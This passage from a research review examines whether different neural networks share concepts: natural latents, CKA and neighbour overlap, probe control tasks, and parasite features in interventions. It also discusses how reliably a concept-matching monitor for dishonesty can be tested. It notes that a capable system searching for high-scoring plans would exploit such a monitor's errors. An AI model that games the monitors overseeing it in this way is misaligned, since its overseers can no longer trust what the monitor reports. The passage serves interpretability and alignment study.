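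They then weighted each shared connection by how closely the two networks agree on its length. Stricter settings lowered the scores and flattened the trend, both for neighbours and for trees. But even their middle setting is very strict. A 1% disagreement in length cuts the weight to 0.37, and a 10% disagreement cuts it almost to zero. Two networks could fail this test and still be similar enough for most practical matching.

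Shi and colleagues also question how much global structure the trees capture. Such a tree always connects each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the connections that image and language models shared were of this kind. The other shared connections were more common than chance would predict, but showed no clear trend with model size. The tree result therefore seems to be mostly the neighbour result in another form.

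### Agreement on larger sets of pictures

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement between networks survives when the set is large enough to offer both of them closer matches. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a bus because the set has no better match. If the set has 15 million, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

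| Number of pictures and captions | Overlap for k = 10 | Overlap for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but for most inputs an image network and a language model share almost none of the ten nearest neighbours. When the neighbour lists grew with the data set, so that they always contained 1% of the inputs, the overlap stayed stable. With a million pictures, the trend with capability disappeared for lists of ten and came back for lists containing 1% of the inputs.

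Shi and colleagues respond that the collapse at a fixed k is at least partly an effect of scale, since each input's tenth neighbour is closer in a larger set. This makes the test harder, but Koepke and colleagues wanted a harder test. On the same test, pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. That range may overstate the overlap between unrelated models, because some pairs came from the same family, such as OpenLlama models with 3 and 13 billion weights.

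When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer descriptions of ImageNet photographs, the image and language models became more similar, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. The image and language models' rankings of all the distances between pictures agreed only 51% to 58% as much as the rankings of two image networks did. But six language models ordered pictures in nearly the same way even within a single class, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across families.

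This is fairly encouraging for matching one language model to another, which most of the alignment proposals require. It gives less support to the larger claim that the similarity comes from reality, because language models are trained on much of the same internet text and could share its omissions and mistakes.

Koepke and colleagues checked whether the original trend has continued in newer models. They tested 55 language models and used the older ones to predict how similar the newer ones should be to an image network. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average similarity. The trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks, but recent models do so well on these that the benchmarks leave little room to measure progress.

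### Untrained networks and unsolved problems

Chance correction removes the similarity that remains when the inputs are shuffled, but not the similarity that any two networks would have from processing the same text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured this second kind by comparing 14 language models on 800 problems, first with their trained weights and then with random ones.

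| Measure | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Some of the untrained networks' CKA probably comes from their width, because most of these models have thousands of neurons per layer and there were only 800 inputs. Width can't explain the neighbour overlap, which would be about 0.6% by chance. The overlap more likely arises because random weights preserve much of a text's structure, so two problems with similar wording and the same format start out similar and often stay similar through the network.

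Usama and Chang conclude that training makes networks less similar, and that the remaining similarity isn't evidence of convergence on a common model of reality. The first conclusion fits their averages, although their scores for trained networks vary widely with the layers and problems, and some are above 0.864. The second doesn't follow, because training could replace a similarity based on wording with a smaller one based on meaning. The overall score would then fall while the networks gained concepts in common. In Lan and colleagues' control, features of a trained network rarely matched those of a copy with random weights, which suggests that what untrained networks share isn't what trained networks learn. Readers can infer little about learned concepts from a raw score of 0.6 unless researchers also report the score for untrained networks.

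The second surprise was that trained models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. Their CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 and 0.584. If similarity came from understanding the problem correctly, we would expect the opposite.

CKA also tends to rise when there are fewer inputs, so comparing groups of different sizes can be misleading. But in four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the unsolved problems were the larger group and still scored higher (0.962, compared with 0.827 for problems that all four solved). The pattern was clear for questions about science and common misconceptions, and negligible for commonsense questions. It reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang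 suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

They also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Concepts that describe the input may therefore be easier to match than those involved in producing an answer. A probe for correctness hardly transferred between models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

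Two networks' activations can diverge in late layers while their directions for particular words still correspond. *SharedSAE* compared what features do in four models, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a similar comparison for words. For each word, it finds the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then or later. In an image classifier, the same method gives a direction for each class. A single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including directions for words left out of the fitting. Adding a rotated direction to an image generator's text input changes the object in the picture. This correspondence is encouraging for concepts that have their own word, but a concept like dishonesty involves much more than a tendency to produce the word "dishonest".

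### Networks with different designs

Most of the language models in these studies are transformers, as are nearly all current language models, so some of their similarity may come from this shared design. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope. Each network took its input from a different image network, whose weights stayed fixed. The prediction networks that relied on transformers usually became more similar in their neighbours during training, but the one that relied on a ResNet, an older design, remained different.

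Li and colleagues take this as a sign that design limits convergence. But the network with the ResNet was the worst planner in four of the five environments, and in one task it succeeded only 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. Huh and colleagues predict convergence only among capable networks, so a weak network that stays different is not evidence against their prediction. A capable network with an unfamiliar design would be a better test, and it would more closely resemble the future systems Wentworth had in mind.

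### What an overall score implies for one concept

Suppose network A represents ten concepts in ten perpendicular directions, and their strengths vary independently. Nine vary equally, and the tenth, dishonesty, varies a third as much because it seldom comes up. Network B is identical but lacks the dishonesty direction. Over many inputs, the CKA between them is 0.999. Small differences also have little effect on real scores. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of pictures and captions, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Neighbour overlap would also miss the absence of the dishonesty direction if dishonesty rarely decides which texts are closest.

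Now suppose that A and B both represent dishonesty perfectly, but that the other nine concepts in A are unrelated to the other nine in B. If all ten concepts vary equally, the CKA is 0.1, even though a linear map could transfer dishonesty exactly. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that the networks have nothing useful in common. Similarly, a neighbour overlap of 0.16 between pictures and captions is compatible with Moayeri and colleagues' success in attaching words to image networks.

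Even a high correlation for the particular concept doesn't establish what the networks are representing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, relate this to a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in the 1980s. If a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in bad light, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog or horse in bad light" and is always right. Two networks could share this state exactly, including its response to horses, so comparing them would not show which interpretation is correct. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for.

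## When a concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart

Researchers can only measure similarity between networks that exist, but the alignment proposal depends on finding human concepts in systems that nobody has built yet. A proof would apply to those systems too, provided its assumptions hold for them.

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state in *Natural Latents*. This obstacle to guaranteeing a counterpart is associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in 1975 about theories that fit all the same observations. In the 2022 research sprint's toy world, a rule happened to connect one model's variable to the other model's states, but equal predictions alone don't ensure that such a rule exists.

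### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how likely every combination of values is, but the latent (unobserved) variables they use to explain why X₁ and X₂ are related may be quite different. When can Alice be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that the value of his always fixes the value of hers?

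The answer depends on two properties. A variable M mediates between the observations if they are independent given M:

P(x₁, x₂ | m) = P(x₁ | m) · P(x₂ | m)

A variable R is redundant if each observation determines it without help from the other:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature has both properties, at least approximately. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states, including every particle's position and speed, of two separate regions in a container of gas at equilibrium. Either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other, so temperature also mediates. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

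A variable can have one property without the other. The temperature together with the position of one particle in the first region still mediates, but it isn't redundant, because that position can't be determined from the second region. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because even if we know the gas is warmer than 20, a reading of 80 degrees in one region still helps us predict the other.

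### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same bicycle, taken on different days, with nothing in common except the bicycle's colour. The colour is redundant because either photograph shows it. Let M be any variable that mediates between the photographs, meaning that they are independent given M. If M left open whether the bicycle is red or blue, seeing a red bicycle in the first photograph would give us information about the second that we could not get from M, and the photographs would not be independent given M. M must therefore determine the colour.

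With two observations, the argument fits on one line:

H(R | M) = H(R | M, X₂) ≤ H(R | X₂) = 0

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a variable, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. The first step holds because X₁ determines R, and X₂ adds no information about X₁ once M is known. The inequality holds because extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, and the final zero follows from redundancy.

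This guarantees that if Alice's latent variable is natural, any mediating variable of Bob's determines it, because a natural latent variable is redundant. If Bob's variable is natural too, each determines the other, so the translation works in both directions.

The converse also holds. If Alice's variable mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of any mediating variable Bob chooses, it must be a natural latent. Bob could use the first photograph itself as his latent variable. It explains nothing, but it mediates, because someone who already has the first photograph can't learn anything more about it from the second. The second photograph mediates for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each photograph alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

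For example, Alice's variable might combine the bicycle's colour with the weather on the first day, and Bob's might combine the colour with the weather on the second. Both variables mediate. Neither determines the other, because each includes a day's weather that the other omits, but both determine the colour.

### A thousand flips, twice

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for approximate redundancy and give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

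The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch may have a different median, mostly when the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The chance of this is 0.06, and the uncertainty in that case is roughly 1 bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

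In the general theorem, the errors in the two conditions add up:

H(R | M) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy) = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The one-line argument gives a tighter limit of 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. With either limit, someone who knows only the coin's bias can nearly always correctly predict the median.

The median isn't a natural latent, though. It doesn't mediate, because even if Carol already knew "mostly heads", seeing 900 heads in the first batch would lead her to expect about 900 in the second. The theorem still covers the median, because it requires the concept being transferred to be redundant and the other model's variable to mediate. This helps with concept matching, since a concept such as "dog" could never account for everything two photographs have in common.

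### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. The theorem allows mediation and redundancy to be approximate, but it requires this agreement to be exact. A more capable system usually predicts better, so exact agreement is most plausible where the weaker system already predicts about as well as possible. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of general relativity, which reduces to Newton's theory of gravity in the appropriate limit, where Newton's concepts carry over. They suggest that scientists could look for natural latents to choose concepts that will carry over to the next theory.

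Alice and Bob also need to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, because temperature may mediate under one division but not under another. For example, two regions of gas that touch have more in common than their temperature, since whatever happens at the boundary affects both.

Bob's variable also has to mediate, which is harder to check in a neural network than in a probabilistic model. After a language model reads the first half of a text, its predictions for the second half depend on the activations it has computed so far, so all those activations together mediate, at least for the model's own predictions. But a transformer keeps activations for every token, and together they contain practically the whole text. Researchers usually study one layer at one token, and the few thousand activations there may well leave out something that the two halves share.

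Finally, a natural latent may not exist. Suppose each town's weather, rainy or dry, matches its region's general weather 85% of the time, so any two towns in the region agree about 75% of the time. Alice explains this agreement by the regional weather. Bob uses the first town's weather as his variable, and he can't reliably work out Alice's variable from it. No exact natural latent exists here. Any combination of rain and dryness can occur in the two towns, so no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each town's weather alone.

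If a hundred towns are split into two groups of fifty, however, the weather in most towns of either group almost always matches the regional weather, which makes the regional weather very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a biased die: treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 gives a much better guarantee than treating each roll separately. The guarantee therefore suits concepts like dogs, which leave plenty of evidence in many places, but it's far from obvious that human values do the same.

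### What training fixes

A related field of mathematics studies identifiability, meaning when data or a training task fixes a model's internal variables up to some simple transformation. Its best-known result is that data alone can't fix the latent variables of a sufficiently flexible model. For example, two independent quantities, the horizontal error and the vertical error, can describe where darts land. But if the darts form a round, bell-shaped cloud, two diagonal axes describe it equally well, and more darts won't show which pair is right. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) explains that a sufficiently flexible model can convert any set of latent variables into such a cloud, rotate it, and convert it back. The new variables fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. Natural latents avoid this problem because the division into X₁ and X₂ adds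 structure that a single cloud of data doesn't have.

Zhang and colleagues try to solve this problem by looking at how networks learn. They represent all data as lists of +1s and −1s, so that any function can be written as a sum of products of the entries. The degree of a function is the largest number of entries in any of its products, so x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ has degree 3. They assume that training tends to find solutions with a low total degree.

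For a single task, learning the underlying variables never lowers the total complexity, because solving the task directly is at least as simple. But many tasks can use the same variables, which only have to be learned once. If d binary variables generate the data, learning them lowers the total once the tasks together become simpler by more than d². With ten variables, the threshold is 100, so 34 tasks that each become simpler by 3 are enough. Under some further assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network recovers the variables that generated the data. This makes two of Huh and colleagues' reasons for convergence, many tasks and simple solutions, more precise. But the result is sensitive to the network's design, presumably because the design affects which functions are simple for it. Two systems with very different designs could therefore learn different variables.

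### Equal predictions and linear maps

For the last layer of a language model, a stronger result holds. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a theorem about models that score each possible output y by the dot product of the last activations with a vector for that output. If a(x) stands for network A's last activations on input x, and v_y for its output vectors, then

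log( p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ) = a(x) · (v_y − v_y₀)

Here y₀ is any output chosen for comparison. With at least as many other outputs as neurons, and vectors that point in enough different directions, these equations have only one solution for a(x). Network B has equations of the same kind for its own activations b(x). If both networks give the same probabilities, the left-hand sides are equal, and we can go from one set of activations to the other by a matrix:

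V a(x) = U b(x), so a(x) = V⁻¹U b(x)

The rows of V are the differences between output vectors in A, and the rows of U are the differences between output vectors in B. Suppose each network has two neurons and the log ratios for some input are 2 and 3. If A's differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activations must be (2, 3). If B's are (2, 0) and (0, 1), its activations must be (1, 3). The map from B to A doubles the first activation for every input.

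This theorem is the best theoretical support for the linear translation maps that researchers fit between networks. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons per layer, so it easily has enough outputs for the theorem. The two networks can have different designs and numbers of layers, but their last layers must be the same size. The theorem doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers usually look for concepts.

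It also assumes identical predictions, which separately trained networks never quite have. Nielsen and colleagues show that nearly identical predictions aren't enough, at least by the usual measure, KL divergence:

KL = average over x of Σ_y p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) )

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities. Suppose both models are 99.98% sure that a picture shows a truck. A gives "car" 0.019% and "horse" 0.001%, and B swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence for this picture is only about 0.0005, because unlikely outputs contribute little to it. But the odds of car against horse differ by a factor of 361 between the models, and these odds help determine where the truck lies in activation space.

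Nielsen and colleagues use this to build pairs of models, rearranging the clusters of activations and lengthening the output vectors. Longer vectors make both models more certain of the same answers. In the table, a linear similarity of 1 would mean that a linear map turns one model's activations exactly into the other's.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity |
|---|---|---|
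| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something like this also happened in ordinary training, with image classifiers that had only two neurons in the last layer. They were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. The example probably exaggerates the problem for larger models, because with so few neurons the ten classes have to crowd around the centre in some order. In a separate experiment with artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers became more similar.

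### Matching scores instead of probabilities

A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' scores for each output (called logits) before they become probabilities:

D² = average over x of ‖scores_A(x) − scores_B(x)‖²

In the truck example, this distance is large because the scores for "car" and "horse" count as much as the score for "truck". If D is small enough, the last activations must be close to linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues also prove a version for single concepts. If a linear probe reads a concept perfectly from A, then some linear probe on B has an error of at most

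½ k² D²

The error is the KL divergence between the concept's probabilities in A and those from B's probe. The number k measures how heavily A's probe has to weight the output scores to reproduce the concept. A concept that strongly affects which word comes next needs only small weights. One that barely affects the scores may need very large weights, and then even a small D guarantees little. This could well be true of a rare or subtle concept such as dishonesty.

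It would be convenient if a low KL divergence ensured a small D. It does if no probability falls below some value τ:

D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

But with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Real models give many tokens probabilities much lower than 1/50,000.

This affects distillation, in which developers train a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by lowering the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues tested distillation on artificial pictures of birds, using a teacher that had learned both the species and attributes such as crest colour. Linear probes recovered the attributes very poorly from students trained with KL divergence. Students trained to match the teacher's scores preserved them much better. So a developer who expects a probe built for the teacher to work on the student should probably check which loss the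 training used.

### Identical outputs from different internals

Two networks whose outputs match perfectly can still differ in their earlier layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows what the network does for every possible input.

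One of the networks, which produces a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures would be the parents of the next generation and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it new random weights, and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same.

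Each neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture, and these pictures differ greatly between the two networks. In the evolved network, the left and right sides are symmetrical from early on, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the pictures are patchy, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the copy produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces of unrelated concepts affect each other.

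The difference remained when they tried directions other than single neurons, including random changes to all the weights at once. This addresses the objection that the tidy concepts might lie along those other directions.

A researcher who found mouth width in the evolved network would probably not find it in the copy. That alone isn't very surprising, because the copy learned from only one skull, so it never saw mouth width vary. A copy trained on many different skulls would have been more likely to represent it. The missing symmetry is harder to explain, because the one picture was symmetric and using that symmetry would have halved the work. Still, Kumar and colleagues describe their evidence as coming from a toy domain, and it remains a hypothesis that large language models are fractured in this way.

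*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in terms of interventions: two representations can be equivalent on everything a system observes and still lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes something.

### A system that models particles

In the 2020 exchange, Wentworth expected some form of concept matching to succeed eventually, but he argued that methods that rely on a network using the concept directly would fail in the long run. His recurring example was the physics simulator, which has no part that stands for any animal. With practically unlimited computing power, such a simulator would predict better than anything else, so a system would not need the concept of a koala.

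Current networks have nowhere near enough computing power to simulate particles, so they have to use abstractions. Wentworth thought there was probably a wide range of conditions in which a network would use concepts like "koala", or even human values, directly. But nobody knows where that range ends, and a system might stop using a human concept long before it could simulate particles, as soon as it had the computing power for something more accurate. He compared methods that depend on such concepts to a wooden bridge design that is certain to fail beyond some unknown length.

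*Natural Latents* partly answers this worry. Suppose two photographs, taken an hour apart, each clearly show whether a koala is present, and the state of the simulation mediates between them. If the other assumptions hold, that state determines whether there is a koala, so the concept still has a counterpart.

The theorem puts no limit on how complicated the counterpart can be. The function for temperature is simple because it depends on the average energy of the particles' motion, but the one for a koala might be an enormous rule about arrangements of atoms. The product of two large primes determines both primes, yet nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Bob's variable could even be the first photograph itself, so the theorem guarantees no more about a physics simulation than about raw pixels. Someone still has to find a function that extracts the information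 with a reasonable amount of computation. Even the unlimited examples available to the commenter's separate model don't make such a function easy to learn or quick to run.

One critic in the thread rejected the premise that a powerful system would throw away its abstract concepts, arguing that this depends on how people build the system. Human brains seem to have several versions of a concept at once. For example, someone might define a sandwich, see a counterexample, and decide that the definition was wrong. Engineers could similarly build a system that keeps many models of the world, including abstract ones, alongside its most detailed one.

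Wentworth hoped that people would build systems differently, but he thought this would require some criterion besides prediction for choosing the right abstractions. A makeshift criterion might work for years and then fail without warning as computers improved. He also read the sandwich example differently. In his view, the person had one concept all along and had described it badly.

The critic seems right that the behaviour of an ideal predictor doesn't settle what real systems will do. Nobody can simulate a koala atom by atom, so real systems have to compress what they observe. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited room to pass information from its observations to its predictions will often tend to represent a natural latent, because a natural latent contains only what every mediator must contain. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and the skull network shows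 that training doesn't always find the compact solution.

Developers could at least watch for the change that Wentworth predicted. If a linear probe can read a concept from one generation of models, but only a large network can read it from the next, the newer models may have stopped using the concept directly.

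## How to tell whether a match is correct

Developers can notice that newer models have stopped using a concept directly only if their probes found the right concept in the older ones. Wentworth raised this problem in 2020 when he asked exactly what researchers would train the commenter's separate model to do. He said they could make up a criterion, but they couldn't reliably tell where it would fail.

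The commenter thought the criterion was fairly simple. Suppose a feature in network A gives the odds that a picture contains a dog. The separate model, or matcher, is trained to output the same number from network B's activations for the same picture. Any loss function would do, as long as it is lowest when the two agree exactly. In practice they won't agree exactly, so researchers have to decide which errors are acceptable for their purpose. Someone sorting holiday photographs, for example, can accept an occasional wolf labeled as a dog. The commenter suggested finding errors by looking for inputs on which the matcher and network A's feature disagree, and possibly having people judge them. The commenter admitted that the procedure was hacky but was relatively confident in the general idea.

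This specifies the right output for every input that both networks can process, which answers Wentworth's question but not his objection about inputs nobody has tried.

### What a clean test proves

If the matcher disagrees with A on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean result leaves plausible, we can set this chance to 5%:

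(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 random cases without a disagreement, researchers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a monitor that reads a million texts a day could still make up to about 300 errors a day.

The bound is less reassuring for rare concepts. If one text in 10,000 is dishonest, a matcher that labels every text "honest" is wrong about only 0.01% of texts. It has a 37% chance of passing the test, because that is the chance that 10,000 random texts include no dishonest ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the matcher separately on dishonest texts, if they can collect enough of them.

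The bound also applies only to cases from the same source as the test. Testing on ten thousand photographs of dogs on grass doesn't bound the error rate for cartoons, or for photographs of dogs on snow. A future system will receive inputs that no current source contains. If it also searches for plans that score well on the matched concept, it will tend to pick plans that the matcher scores too highly, and these will be very different from a random sample.

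So Wentworth was right that testing can't give the warning he wanted. In his later work on natural latents, he tries to give a principled criterion, but its conditions are hard to check in a neural network. The commenter's approach seems good enough for a tool that people use on familiar inputs and can correct when it fails.

### Matchers that learn the concept themselves

A matcher can also pass a fair test without having found a concept that B learned. Suppose B has random weights, so it has learned nothing about dogs. Its activations may still contain nearly all the information in a picture. A large enough matcher can use A's labels to learn to recognise dogs from those activations, much as it could from the raw pixels.

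In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

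| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one would have done almost as well with arbitrary tags. The choice of measure can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

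Researchers still use control tasks, although they disagree about how to design them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 74% on random tags. This score made it look like the least selective probe tested, but other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

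A better control tests for a specific shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

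A natural control is to train the same kind of matcher on an untrained copy of B. If it finds dogs with 98% accuracy in B and 97% in the copy, most of its accuracy comes from the matcher's own training, not from what B has learned. Such a matcher might still be good enough for someone who only wants a dog detector. But because it learned the concept from A's labels, it doesn't use anything B has learned about dogs that A hasn't, and it gives no information about how B will behave.

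### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that a flexible enough map can pass even intervention tests, which check what B does with the matched structure.

Researchers test matches on tasks such as completing the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second person is giving. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two sentences and use an invertible map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They copy the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from one sentence to the other, convert everything back, and let the network finish running. The match passes the test if the network now gives the same answer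 as the algorithm would if its variable were replaced in the same way.

Sutter and colleagues proved that some map passes every such test, for any network and any algorithm, if five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer can lead to every possible output, given the right activations.
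4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition lets a map identify the exact input from the activations. The third ensures that, for any answer the algorithm requires, some activations produce it. A map with no limit on its complexity can then link each input to activations that produce the required answer, like a lookup table.

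In experiments, the fifth condition was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. For a model with 410 million weights, their largest map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until about step 3,000. A linear map's success followed the model's performance much more closely.

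The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can find such a map for every algorithm. In a simpler task, none of the maps tested did better than about 50% for one of the three algorithms, probably because even the largest map was too small. The maps for the mango task also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training data. This problem did not show up on new sentences with familiar names, so the result of a test on unseen inputs depends on what is new about them.

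### What linear maps assume

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out most lookup tables. A linear probe on a layer of 4,000 neurons has 4,001 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise arbitrary labels for a million inputs. If the probe predicts a concept accurately on a million inputs, the activations must already be arranged so that the concept is easy to read. Later layers may also be able to use what a linear probe can read, since each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs.

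However, a linear search can miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a sentence is sarcastic and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it isn't. The activations are enough to determine whether a sentence is sarcastic, but no straight line separates the two groups.

It is an open question how often large models store variables non-linearly and use them in their computations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a pretrained large language model that does this. Small networks that repeat sequences of symbols do, and researchers dispute whether a model trained on the board game Othello does. Sutter and colleagues think the wider evidence shows that some concepts are non-linear, and they conclude that there is no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. They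 recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features.

That advice is sensible for current models, but it becomes harder to follow as systems become more capable. If a system stops using a human concept directly, as Wentworth expected, the concept's true counterpart may be too complicated for a linear map to capture. Researchers would then have to allow more flexible maps, which are also more likely to produce false matches.

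### Connecting two unrelated directions

Even a linear map can pass an intervention test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are".

A small example shows how a model can seem to follow it. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network depends on it. The second controls the verb, which is singular if y is negative and plural if y is positive. Both subjects are singular, so y is −1 for both. Now describe the layer with two new coordinates:

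p = x, q = y − 2x

For "the man", x and y are both −1, so p is −1 and q is 1. To intervene on gender, we replace p with its value for "the woman", which is 1, and keep q at 1. Converting back gives x = 1 and y = q + 2p = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The network never used gender to choose the verb. The verb changed because the map holds q fixed, which forces y to change whenever x does.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for the gender rule in a Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also prove that a rotation alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

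Their second case is more worrying because the false match looked reasonable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and researchers had suggested that language models might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a feature that seemed to hold the carried one. When they replaced its value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the model's answer changed from 91 to 81, the expected sum without the carry.

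They then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly needed the feature to add, even though the feature could control the answer. The test isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The positions of ordinary inputs also helped distinguish genuine features from parasite features. For one genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

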